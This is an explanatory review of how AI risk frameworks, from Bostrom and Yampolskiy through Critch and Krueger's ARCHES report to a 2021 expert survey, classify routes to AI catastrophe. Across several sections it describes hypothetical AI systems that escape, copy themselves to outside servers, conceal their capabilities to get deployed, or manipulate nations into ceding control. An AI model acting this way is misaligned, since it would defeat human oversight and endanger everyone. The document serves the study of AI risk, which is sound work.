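# How risk frameworks of the 2020s reorganized the early lists of routes to AI catastrophe

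## The early lists of routes to AI catastrophe

AI risk research studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do very large harm, up to human extinction. In the 2010s a handful of writers compiled long lists of ways this could happen. The lists were rather mixed, and included both a system outwitting its makers and a cosmic ray altering a critical bit of memory. From 2020 on, researchers, AI developers and governments sorted much of the same material into schemes with a few named categories. Whether an old item got its own category depended a good deal on the scheme's sorting rule.

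A *route* (or pathway) is one causal story that runs from AI to catastrophe. In one such story, a company trains a system with the wrong goal, and the system copies itself onto outside servers, gathers resources in secret and then disables human opposition. An *early catalogue* is a pre-2020 list or classification of routes. A *framework* is a scheme that sorts routes into categories by a stated rule, and its *classification axis* is the property it sorts by, such as who intended the harm or when things went wrong. Ideally the categories are exhaustive and exclusive, so that every case fits exactly one. In practice, drawing up a framework involves a lot of discretion, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which reviews several of the recent schemes, calls their coverage and categories "fairly subjective".

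*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users want. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the latter as civilization crippled beyond recovery. Some writers count only extinction, which excludes a world where everybody lives on under an unbreakable dictatorship.

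### Bostrom's single winner

The later lists mostly start from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), or argue with it. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, wrote one long argument whose branches work as a catalogue. The branches divide by how many AI systems end up in power. In the main case, a single AI becomes far more capable than any human and gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take over the world. Even a minor mistake in how the programmers specified its goal can then be fatal, as John Danaher explains in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Bostrom sorts the fatal failures, which he calls malignant, by what happens to the goal. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, gives examples in her notes, *Superintelligence 12*. In *perverse instantiation*, the AI does what its makers asked in a way they never meant. For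 example, an AI told to make people smile manipulates their facial muscles. In *infrastructure profusion*, it turns most resources into equipment for its task. Even a modest goal can lead to this, since an AI whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips can always use more resources to check that there really are ten. In *mind crime*, it runs simulations detailed enough to have moral standing and mistreats them.

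Mind crime doesn't fit easily in that group. Grace's notes define a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction, and a reader commented that mistreating simulations doesn't stop actual humans from doing anything. Mind crime fits better under the wider definition in the EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode*, which includes any existential catastrophe.

Bostrom calls the other branch, where no single agent takes over, *multipolar*. *Superintelligence 17*, Grace's notes on that chapter, describes how it could go badly without any attack. If machines become cheap substitutes for human workers, wages fall to roughly the price of the machine, which may be less than a person needs to live on, and the owners of capital receive all the income. If new digital minds draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the pool runs short, and programs reproduce much faster than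 people. Grace adds that the book's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably doesn't reflect a consensus that a single winner is more likely.

### Yampolskiy's grid

While Bostrom asked what a superintelligence would do with a flawed goal, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asked how a system becomes dangerous in the first place. He believed his 2015 paper, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, was the first systematic classification of such pathways. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* sorts them by when the system acquires its dangerous property (before or after deployment) and by what causes it. The cause can be external (a deliberate act, a mistake, or an accident of the system's surroundings) or internal (the system modifies itself). Combining the two timings with the four causes gives eight categories.

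| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds robot soldiers or cyber weapons | A hacker flips a sign, and a system meant to cure cancer maximizes cancer cases |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system mishears a command, or a user gives a foolish one |
| Environment | Astronomers pick up an alien signal that contains a complete AI | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
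| Independently | A "seed" AI improves itself and sheds its built-in rules | The AI passes every test for years, then takes over |

Yampolskiy did not think the cells equally important. He wrote that most safety research dealt with poor design, and he wanted more attention for the top row because a designer who wants a harmful AI can build in every other kind of flaw on purpose. Deliberate malevolence therefore includes the other dangers. It also can't be dismissed with the common reply that the feared behaviour is a side effect competent engineers will avoid, because in this case the engineers want that behaviour.

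The problems do not fit neatly into the grid. Yampolskiy concedes that most of them would fit several cells and that he put each where it seemed most likely to occur. For self-improving systems, where the line between before and after deployment blurs, he distinguishes instead between before and after the system surpasses human ability. He places groups of AIs that are safe individually but dangerous together in the "independently" column, though it isn't clear that any of these systems has modified itself. He mentions wars between AIs only in the conclusion and assigns them to no cell. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell later objected that the scheme is not exhaustive. Even so, it was still in use in 2024, when *The AI risk repository*, a database of published AI risks, took it as the starting point for its own causal taxonomy.

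### Sotala's menu and Turchin and Denkenberger's map

Kaj Sotala objected to the standard story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. His 2018 chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, breaks that story into separate dimensions and lists alternatives for each. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) gives the resulting table. The dimensions are how large an advantage the AI gains, how capable it must be before it turns on people, where its capability comes from, how it becomes autonomous, and whether there is one AI or several. A scenario combines one choice from each. Without the threshold for turning on people, which is a sliding scale, the finest-grained entries combine in 324 ways, though many of those would make little sense. Two of the alternatives proved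 especially useful. An AI might need only *crucial capabilities*, such as skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulation, and be unimpressive at everything else. It also might never have to escape, because its owners release it for profit, out of confidence in its safety, for ethical or criminal reasons, or in desperation. Sotala also broadened the list to include scenarios in which an AI gains only a *major strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to cause a catastrophe of ten million or more deaths but not enough to dominate the world.

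The largest of the early catalogues, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), came out the same year. It sorts several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is, on the theory that different disasters dominate at different stages. The stages run from narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, through "young" AI, which is slightly above human level and fighting for survival, to "mature" AI, which rules the Earth or spreads into the galaxy. The second axis is agency: whether the disaster traces to human error, human malice, a gamble for profit, the AI's own goals, or the interaction of many agents. Turchin and Denkenberger chose power because it correlates with time, and so indicates how long there is to prepare, and agency because it indicates whom to watch. They also used the table to look for risks that other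 writers had "orphaned", including AI-equipped computer viruses and a ruling AI that halts, stopping everything it runs.

They define catastrophe as extinction or the end of civilization and expressly exclude technological unemployment and lesser losses of human potential, yet their table includes both. Unemployment has its own cell, on the grounds that people whose labour is worthless might dwindle over a century or so, like a species that loses its habitat. The table also includes an AI that leaves for space and forbids humans to build another, on the grounds that people stuck on Earth without AI could not stop an asteroid or an engineered plague. The definition therefore excludes almost nothing, provided one can describe how a bad situation eventually leads to extinction.

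### Why refuting one route is not enough

Sotala calls this kind of list *disjunctive*, after the term in logic for an "or" statement. He had already used the word in a series of blog posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), to answer critics who thought the case for AI risk depended on every step in a sequence being true. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains the difference in terms of probability. A disaster that requires A, B and C is at most as likely as the least likely of the three, whereas a disaster that any one of them would cause is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

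Some made-up numbers show why the number of routes matters. If a route has five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole route has about a 3% chance, and a critic can fairly call it far-fetched. With five such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 15%. Ruling out one of the five lowers that only to about 12%.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes at length, grants that an evil genius could build an army of murderous robots, but argues that this would take a person with both the wish and the talent, a loyal, competent and silent team, and enough luck to avoid detection. If he is right, this is a decent argument against malevolent design, at least by a small group, though Yampolskiy's military programmes would not need the secrecy. It has no bearing on design errors, or on companies that hand over control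 because it is profitable. Pinker also argues that intelligence is skill at attaining goals and does not bring with it any wish to dominate. If he is right about that, it rules out several routes, those in which an AI seizes power for its own ends.

A weakness of the disjunctive argument is that routes can share a step. If the five routes above all had the same first step, the total probability would fall only from 15% to 14%, but a critic who refuted that step would refute all five routes. The EA Forum entry treats both models as simplifications because real disasters mix "and" with "or". Other objections don't depend on a particular step, so adding more routes doesn't answer them. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists a few, including that human extinction is rare and should start from a low probability, and that nobody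 has tested this style of reasoning against experience.

A longer list of routes does not automatically mean a larger risk, because a writer can split one route into three without making the world more dangerous. Sotala noted in 2016 that the ways he listed for an AI to gain a decisive advantage were not mutually exclusive, and Turchin and Denkenberger left the relative probability of their scenarios to future work. If the routes are distinct enough, however, the disjunctive argument does establish that blocking one can leave others open. For example, a perfect method for aligning a superintelligence would not stop a virus that runs on narrow AI and does what a terrorist wants.

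### Twelve routes

The numbered list below merges near-duplicates from the four catalogues. The routes overlap, and a single disaster could easily involve three of them.

1. Fast takeover by one system. An AI improves itself, escapes and strikes before anyone can respond. This is Bostrom's main case and what Sotala calls the classic takeover.
2. Power shared among several AIs. No system wins outright, and humans lose out in the competition. It comes from Bostrom's multipolar chapter, which *Superintelligence 17* summarizes.
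3. Malevolent design. Someone builds an AI in order to do harm. Yampolskiy ranks it as the most dangerous route of all.
4. Misuse. Someone turns an AI to harmful ends through hacking, false data or plain orders, as in the "on purpose, after deployment" cell of Yampolskiy. The bioterrorist who designs pathogens with narrow AI comes from Turchin and Denkenberger.
5. Design error. The makers mean well and get the goal or the code wrong. Bostrom's perverse instantiation belongs here, and so do both of the "by mistake" cells in Yampolskiy.
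6. Hardware or environmental accident. A flipped bit, or an AI of unknown origin, again from Yampolskiy.
7. Self-modification. The system rewrites itself and loses its safeguards on the way: the "independently" column in Yampolskiy.
8. Brain emulation. Engineers copy a human brain into software. Yampolskiy expects greed and envy with much more power behind them, while Turchin and Denkenberger consider a world of copies that feel nothing.
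9. AI-driven war. Turchin and Denkenberger describe wars between AIs, and also human wars that drone swarms or automated nuclear command set off.
10. Voluntary handover of power. Companies and governments give AI systems one function after another until they can't do without them. This is the "gradual takeover" in Sotala.
11. Economic displacement. Human labour loses its value and people dwindle, according to Turchin and Denkenberger. Yampolskiy had called technological unemployment a mild danger.
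12. A permanently bad but survivable future. People live on, confined to Earth by an indifferent AI or ruled by a worldwide surveillance state. Both versions are in Turchin and Denkenberger.

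## Critch and Krueger's 2020 report on existential safety

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked how twenty-nine areas of AI research might make human extinction more or less likely. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and David Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They needed a list of risks to match the research against, so they began by classifying the ways AI could cause human extinction. They did not try to show that any of these was likely. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explained that he wanted to keep readers who put the risk at 1% as well as those who put it at 30%.

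Critch and Krueger limit existential risk to human extinction. Bostrom's wider definition invites arguments about which futures are bad enough to qualify, whereas most people agree that extinction is bad and roughly what it would be. But they define an AI system broadly, as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or come from the same maker. This includes a single chatbot as well as all the self-driving cars in the world taken together.

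### Prepotence

Their central concept is *prepotence*, from an uncommon English word for superior power. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The change is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. Steering it in another direction doesn't count as stopping it.

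The first condition roughly matches what the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, calls *transformative AI*. Critch's example of AI that meets only this condition is a robot salesman that goes door to door and covers the world's roofs with cheap solar panels. It would upend energy markets and geopolitics, but people could stop it by not answering the door. AI could meet the second condition and become unstoppable, even without fighting back, if humanity depended on it the way it depends on electricity, which would be very hard to give up even if everybody wanted to.

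Critch and Krueger name three capabilities, any one of which might make an AI prepotent:

- *Technological autonomy*: the AI outperforms the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research. It could then expand its industry in a way humans can't contend with, much as animals can't contend with ours, or build other systems that are prepotent.
- *Replication speed*: the AI copies itself and uses up physical resources faster than civilization can react. A virus can destroy a large animal this way without being cleverer than the animal, because it only has to get past the immune system.
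- *Social acumen*: the AI manipulates nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Their precedent is the Holocaust, which they trace in large part to one man's speeches and writing in a time of unrest.

Technological autonomy is harder to achieve than it might seem. Many people would call a system superintelligent if it could outperform all the world's best scientists together. Critch gave a more modest example when he explained the idea to the Future of Life Institute: a small factory that does its own science and makes more factories. He found this story more plausible than the replication one, though he didn't hold the view strongly.

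### Why not start from superintelligence?

Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. Critch and Krueger accept that superintelligence is probably possible and probably dangerous. They avoid starting from the concept because an AI could be deadly with only some of those abilities, and because Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume something close to a rational agent with goals. They prefer to look for "minimum viable existential risks". Sotala had taken a similar approach two years earlier with his crucial capabilities.

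Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual argument in order to list its gaps. Its first premise is that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. Prepotence doesn't require this premise, because a swarm of replicating machines could transform the planet without having any goals. Steven Pinker's reply that intelligence brings no wish to dominate therefore doesn't apply to prepotence.

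There is also a practical reason, which is that Critch didn't want people to put off work on extinction risk until superintelligence arrived. CHAI's announcement of the report, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), made the same point, calling prepotence weaker than superintelligence and likely to come first. "Weaker" is slightly loose, since a superintelligence that humans could still switch off would not be prepotent. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post from that October, welcomed the new distinction as a help in analysing the risks.

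Prepotence is hard to test for because the term describes an effect on the world. A developer can test whether a model writes working malware, but nobody can run a test in which all of humanity tries to stop the model. Prepotence also depends on how strong humanity is, so a system can become prepotent without changing if a war leaves people too weak to resist it. Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous theory of how to recognize prepotence in advance, but don't offer one.

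### Where they draw the line for misalignment

A prepotent AI could in principle be benign. It might build clinics and schools around the world and look after everyone forever, even though no one could stop it. Critch and Krueger use survival to separate good prepotent AI from bad. They define *misaligned prepotent AI* (MPAI) as prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive.

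"Misaligned" in MPAI means that humanity would not survive the AI, which differs from the word's usual meaning. If a doomsday cult built a prepotent AI to kill everyone, it would be MPAI even if it did exactly what the cult wanted. A prepotent AI that kept billions of people alive in misery would not count as MPAI. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that "unsurvivable" was the better word and that he disliked the value judgement implicit in "misaligned", but some people who read drafts preferred that term.

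A further case falls between the two categories. Under some prepotent AI, people might always be able to avoid extinction but never do so. Critch and Krueger concede that this case could be very important but set it aside. The omission is significant for anyone worried about slow decline, because a population that dwindles through its own choices may never face conditions it could not have survived.

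### The human fragility argument

Why would a prepotent AI kill everyone, if nobody asked it to? Critch and Krueger answer with what they call the human fragility argument:

1. People need a narrow range of conditions: oxygen, liquid water, complex digestible food, tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation, and an absence of many poisons. Machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars.
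2. A prepotent AI by definition changes the Earth on a global scale, and humans can't stop the change.
3. Many changes that are harmless at first would, if they went on compounding, break one of those conditions.
4. Any particular way of breaking them is unlikely, but there are a great many ways, so the chance that some condition fails is much higher.

Critch and Krueger conclude that humanity could not survive most possible future states of the Earth, so a prepotent AI deployed "absent any effort to render it safe" would probably bring about one of those states. Step 4 repeats the disjunctive argument, using chemistry and physics instead of takeover plots.

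One objection is that the share of all possible future Earths that would kill us isn't the probability that a particular AI will. People design AI systems for purposes, test them and discard many of the bad ones, rather than picking a future Earth at random. Similarly, most ways of arranging the parts of an airliner produce something that cannot fly, but a passenger can infer very little from this about the next flight.

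Critch and Krueger partly accept this. They compare an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, but add that the real risk depends on the distribution the AI comes from, which in turn depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. They decline to estimate how much would be enough. To support pessimism, they cite Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that tightly coupled complex systems should fail catastrophically by default, but they also cite contrary research on organizations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. Strictly, the argument covers only developers who make no effort at safety, and few developers fit that description.

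Another difficulty is that Critch and Krueger define a prepotent change by comparing it with what humanity has already done to the Earth. Humanity survived that, so a change of this size isn't deadly in itself. The danger must come from the change continuing after people want it to end. This is why Critch contrasts prepotent AI with climate change, which people could still halt if they all agreed to.

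Even so, the argument has some force against systems that people design and select, because selection only removes faults that somebody notices. Developers check whether a product works and whether customers like it, and those tests wouldn't detect a side effect that takes fifty years to build up in the atmosphere. Airliners are safe partly because engineers studied earlier crashes, but nobody would be left to study a human extinction. In some cases, the damage comes from the way many products interact, which nobody designed. The argument is strongest in those cases and weakest against a single, carefully tested system.

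Critch went further in the interview. He told the Future of Life Institute that almost all the prepotent AI we could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, because a safe outcome requires steering through a "keyhole" of habitable futures. His conclusion doesn't follow just because few possible states of the Earth are habitable, since we don't know how well developers could steer toward them. Critch allowed that he might be confused and that the task might turn out to be easy. His advice that nobody should build prepotent AI doesn't depend on the stronger claim. If one failure is final and nobody can estimate its probability, building useful AI that people can still switch off seems the better plan.

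### Delegation

Most technical work on AI safety before 2020 dealt with one human and one AI system. Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between humans and AI as *delegation*, in which humans hand responsibility for a task to AI systems. They classify delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, in that order.

| Kind of delegation | Who delegates to what | Example |
|---|---|---|
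| Single/single | One human party to one AI system | A manager gives a task to one AI assistant |
| Single/multi | One human party to several AI systems | A company runs a fleet of AI systems |
| Multi/single | Several human parties to one AI system | The US, China and Russia negotiate over one AI-run cybersecurity protocol |
| Multi/multi | Several human parties to several AI systems | Competing firms trade shares with their own algorithms |

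A company or government can count as a single party if it is united enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Programs count as separate systems if the connections within each are much faster than the connections between them. Critch began using the labels in a course he taught at Berkeley in 2018, because students kept switching between the cases without noticing.

Critch and Krueger prefer "delegation" to "alignment" because the meaning of "alignment" becomes less clear when more than one person or AI system is involved. One can say roughly what it means for an assistant to be aligned with its user, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a system to be aligned with three governments that want different things, or whether "aligned" should describe each of a thousand systems or all of them together. They think successful delegation, with any number of people and systems, requires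 people to understand what an AI will do, to tell it what they want, and to take back control when the first two fail.

### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger's *multiplicity thesis* is that soon after one party can delegate effectively to one powerful AI, others will probably have incentives to acquire a share of control or to copy the capability. Outsiders will want a say in anything so powerful, and the creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories that see what the system does will want their own.

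The thesis is about incentives, so it doesn't rule out Bostrom's single winner. A sufficiently powerful first system could prevent anyone from building a second, and some people advocate this. Critch thinks the plan is logically valid but politically crazy, because it would alienate everyone whose help its advocates need, and because any team large enough to win the race would probably include people who object to taking over the world.

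Critch and Krueger set out two views of what would happen if many parties ended up with powerful and obedient AI systems. On the optimistic view, people will coordinate by ordinary means, as they have before. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy, manages the internet's protocols. If this view is right, technical work on multi/multi delegation can wait.

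On the pessimistic view, technology advances faster than the people in charge of it can adapt. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and set off one of the most dramatic falls in financial market history. In the First World War, generals had not adapted their tactics to the machine gun. In a thought experiment in the report, half of all humans suddenly become able to think a thousand times faster ten years from now. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase. A flood of powerful AI assistants might destabilize society in much the same way, even if each obeyed its owner.

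The disagreement is mainly about how much time people would have. Fourteen years was enough for a treaty on ozone, but a response that slow would be no use against a failure that unfolds in an afternoon. The flash crash is a fairly mild precedent because markets recovered. It shows rapid interaction, but not that AI could do irreversible damage that way. Critch and Krueger don't choose between the views, but they judge it wise to study multi/multi delegation before anyone needs the results, because the most useful pessimism is the kind that prevents its own predictions from coming true.

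Critch was less neutral in the interview. He argued that companies will largely solve single/single alignment on their own, because they can't sell a product that doesn't do what the customer wants. He also argued that as soon as they do, the technology will spread through the economy, leaving no more time to prepare. His first claim is open to doubt, since a product only has to satisfy customers well enough to sell, which may be much less than safety requires. But if Critch is right, progress on alignment makes the multi/multi problem arrive sooner, and researchers have to work on both at the same time.

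### Tier 1: how the fatal deployment happens

Critch and Krueger sort the risks into two tiers by causal distance from extinction. Tier 1 covers the event immediately before extinction, in which either MPAI goes into use or an AI already in use becomes MPAI. Since they were writing for AI developers, they classify these events by asking yes-or-no questions about what the developers did and knew. The questions come in a fixed order, and the first "yes" determines the type.

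1. Was there no single team with primary responsibility for developing the technology? If so, this is Type 1a, *uncoordinated development*.
2. Did the team fail to recognize that the technology was or would become prepotent? Type 1b, *unrecognized prepotence*.
3. Did the team fail to recognize that it was or would become misaligned? Type 1c, *unrecognized misalignment*.
4. Did the deployment happen without the team's voluntary permission? Type 1d, *involuntary deployment*.
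5. If none of these applies, the developers permitted it. Type 1e, *voluntary deployment*.

In their example of Type 1a, Group A runs a powerful AI that isn't prepotent because it lacks one key ability. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, and Group A's system learns about it and gains the ability. Each group followed its own incentives, as countries do when they keep emitting carbon. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that the majority of the most likely risks belong in this category, and that he didn't know how to solve them. The category's boundary is rather vague, because the tree sorts risks by whether any team was "primarily" responsible, while the discussion of the example uses "solely". Almost every AI system builds on other people's published work, so "solely" would put nearly everything in Type 1a.

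Prepotence can go unrecognized because a team releases a modest product and doesn't notice how powerful it has become. Systems may also conceal their power. If developers discard those that look too powerful, the ones that survive may be the ones that hide what they can do, and a system with enough social skill may learn to do this in order to be deployed. A team that misjudged a system's power will also have planned its safety measures on false assumptions, which makes the next mistake more likely.

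In Type 1c, the developers know the system is unstoppable and mean to use it for some permanent good, but they are wrong about what it will do. Critch summed this up as trying to take over the world and accidentally destroying it. He thinks this possibility is why people focus on single/single alignment.

In Type 1d, the developers know the system is dangerous. They might be studying it to defend against it when somebody releases it by mistake, hackers or soldiers take it, or the AI pursues its own deployment and escapes. Type 1e covers people who deploy such a system deliberately. Some are indifferent to human survival, some want a weapon and imagine they can control it, and some have accepted a morally confused argument, possibly from an AI. Critch considered this less plausible in the short term than in the long term.

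The tree covers every MPAI deployment because its last branch takes whatever is left, and its types do not overlap because it stops at the first "yes". Yampolskiy's grid had neither property. But the tree also separates scenarios that look alike. Bostrom's fast takeover by one system is Type 1b if the makers thought it was a harmless assistant, 1c if they knew its power but trusted its goals, and 1d if they knew it was powerful and misaligned but it escaped. Yampolskiy's split between dangers before and after deployment remains only as a subdivision within types.

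The tree also obscures the role of anyone who isn't a developer. In one example from Yampolskiy's grid, a hacker flips a sign in a system meant to cure cancer. If the developers knew the system was prepotent but didn't foresee the attack, the answer to the third question is yes, and the case is classified as unrecognized misalignment, along with honest programming errors and the cosmic ray that flips a bit. Some of the report's own examples also fit awkwardly. Critch and Krueger list under Type 1d a system that becomes MPAI because a human conflict has weakened humanity, but unless the developers foresaw that, an earlier question already assigns it to another type. In 2023, Critch and Stuart Russell built another decision tree, based on accountability and intent.

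### Tier 2: the conditions that make it likely

Tier 2 covers social conditions that make the Tier 1 events more likely. Critch and Krueger do not claim the list is complete, and Critch described it as just "four things that seem pretty worrisome".

| Social condition | How it raises the risk | Tier 1 types affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2a. Unsafe development races | Rivals move effort from safety and security to speed, and a military group might deploy in desperation | All five |
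| 2b. Economic displacement | Automated companies no longer need people as workers or trading partners, so people lose their leverage | 1a |
| 2c. Human enfeeblement | People who rely on AI become weaker in body or mind and manage dangerous technology badly | 1a to 1d |
| 2d. Impaired discourse | People can't discuss extinction risk well enough to act on it | None singled out |

The early lists differed on how serious economic displacement was. Critch and Krueger treat unemployment alone as bleak but survivable. In their account, it becomes a threat to the species when a machine economy can sustain itself without people, because people then have nothing to bargain with and no single developer is responsible for the result.

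To guard against enfeeblement, Critch and Krueger propose monitoring attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and physical health, so that somebody would notice a decline. Impaired discourse differs from the other conditions because it concerns the debate about AI rather than AI itself. False alarms could teach people to ignore warnings, and the subject could become a matter of party loyalty. Researchers might also stop sharing dangerous information, or avoid a topic that reminds people of films. Critch said that people in his own field who meant extinction used the word "safety" because it was more respectable, and ended up claiming that stopping self-driving cars from crashing isn't really AI safety. None of the twenty-nine research directions addresses impaired discourse, which Critch and Krueger leave to social scientists.

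### From rival scenarios to causes and effects

Suppose one person fears a race between AI companies, and another fears an AI whose goals nobody checked properly. The early catalogues tend to list these separately, and the two people might argue over which is more probable. With two tiers, both people can be describing the same catastrophe. Two companies race (Type 2a), and one cuts its testing short and releases a prepotent system with a flaw nobody noticed (Type 1c).

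Probabilities for the Tier 1 types can be added together, because a given deployment has only one type. Tier 2 conditions overlap with those types and with one another, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice. If, for illustration, unrecognized misalignment had a 4% chance of causing extinction and races accounted for half of that, ending the races would cut the chance to 2%. Counting races as a further 2% would be a mistake, because the 4% already includes those disasters.

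It also means there is more than one place to intervene. A treaty that slows the race and a better test for misalignment would both have helped in the example. But Critch and Krueger warn that a fix in one place can do harm in another. Better single/single alignment directly reduces Type 1c, but it may also worsen the race by making competitors more willing to deploy, and worsen enfeeblement by making people more dependent on AI.

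Not every early route fits this structure. Enfeebled people could mismanage some other dangerous technology and die without any MPAI, as Critch and Krueger acknowledge. War between AI-equipped states has no entry of its own. Classing displacement as a cause of something worse also makes it easy to overlook that displacement could itself be a catastrophe, especially to people who don't think only extinction counts.

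### What the report leaves out

Critch and Krueger state two large exclusions. The first is *hazardous deliverables*, other dangerous technologies that AI helps people develop. Their examples are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, all of which people invented without AI. They suggest that related principles of oversight could address these risks, but their research directions don't explicitly cover them.

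This scheme leaves out the bioterrorist in Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue. That is a strange omission from a report about extinction, since an engineered plague is one of the more straightforward ways for everyone to die. The reason is that Tier 1 requires the AI itself to be unstoppable, and in this case only the pathogen is. A terrorist group that deploys a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) belongs in Type 1e, but one that asks an ordinary AI how to make a pathogen is not covered.

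The second exclusion is *suboptimal futures*, in which people survive but civilization stagnates permanently or turns out irreparably flawed. Bostrom treats these as existential risks. Critch and Krueger leave them out to avoid a debate about which futures are bad enough, and because they think most readers won't expect the word "existential" to cover them. This excludes both the worldwide surveillance state and the humans confined to Earth. They leave the status of brain emulation open, declining to decide whether humanity would be extinct if digital copies of human minds survived but no biological humans did.

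## The 2021 survey of existential risk scenarios

Critch and Krueger sorted routes to extinction without estimating how likely each was. In August of the same year, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett put roughly that question to people who worked on AI safety and governance. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports that they wrote to 135 researchers, some independent and others at organizations such as CHAI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They received 75 replies (56%) and published an abbreviated version of the results in June 2021.

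The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the one that had happened. The answers are therefore *conditional* probabilities, so someone who puts the overall risk at 1% can give the same answers as someone who puts it at 50%. Multiplying a scenario's conditional probability by the overall risk gives its unconditional probability. For example, a person who puts the overall risk at 10% and gives war 15% thinks there is a 1.5% chance that an AI-related war causes an existential catastrophe.

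### Five scenarios and two exclusions

Clarke and his co-authors chose the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussion. Two come from "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which describes people slowly losing influence to AI systems (Part 1) and many of those systems suddenly breaking down (Part 2).

| Scenario | What happens | Stated exclusion |
|---|---|---|
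| Superintelligence | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's book | None |
| Influence-seeking AIs (Part 2 of the essay) | Training accidentally produces multiple AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | None |
| Easy-to-measure goals (Part 1 of the essay) | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future | Cases where Superintelligence or influence-seeking AIs also occur |
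| War | Developments in AI exacerbate a war between humans, whose deliberate actions are the immediate cause of the catastrophe | None |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI | Misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI |

The exclusions give some scenarios priority over others, much as the ordered questions in Critch and Krueger's decision tree do. Suppose AIs that maximize sales figures slowly crowd people out of important decisions, and one hostile system then rapidly takes over the world. This counts as Superintelligence, even though it began with easy-to-measure goals. Similarly, if a government releases an AI-designed pathogen in a war that AI brought about, that counts as war.

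The two exclusions do not fully separate the five scenarios. For example, a doomsday cult that deliberately builds a hostile superintelligence fits both Superintelligence and misuse, and neither exclusion determines which one it belongs to. Several respondents complained about such overlaps. The organizers already knew about the problem because they had tested the questions on about ten people, but the testers disagreed about whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive.

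The list is broader than Critch and Krueger's in some respects, since war and misuse each have their own scenario. Clarke and his co-authors also used the wider definition of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction, such as an unbreakable AI-run dictatorship.

### A tie on average, and little agreement

As a group, respondents gave the five scenarios similar probabilities. The median estimate for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were somewhat higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other scenarios".

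The mean probabilities were all close to 17%, which is what someone with no knowledge of the subject might assign to each of the six options. The individual answers, however, show that most respondents did not divide their probability evenly. Of the respondents, 96% gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two, and 64% to at least three. Each scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The averages were similar because people with fairly definite views disagreed about which scenarios were more likely.

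Clarke and his co-authors measured disagreement by the *mean absolute deviation*, the average distance of the answers from their mean. It was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, it would have been about 28 points, so the actual disagreement was roughly a third to two thirds of what total polarization would have produced. For Superintelligence, a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%.

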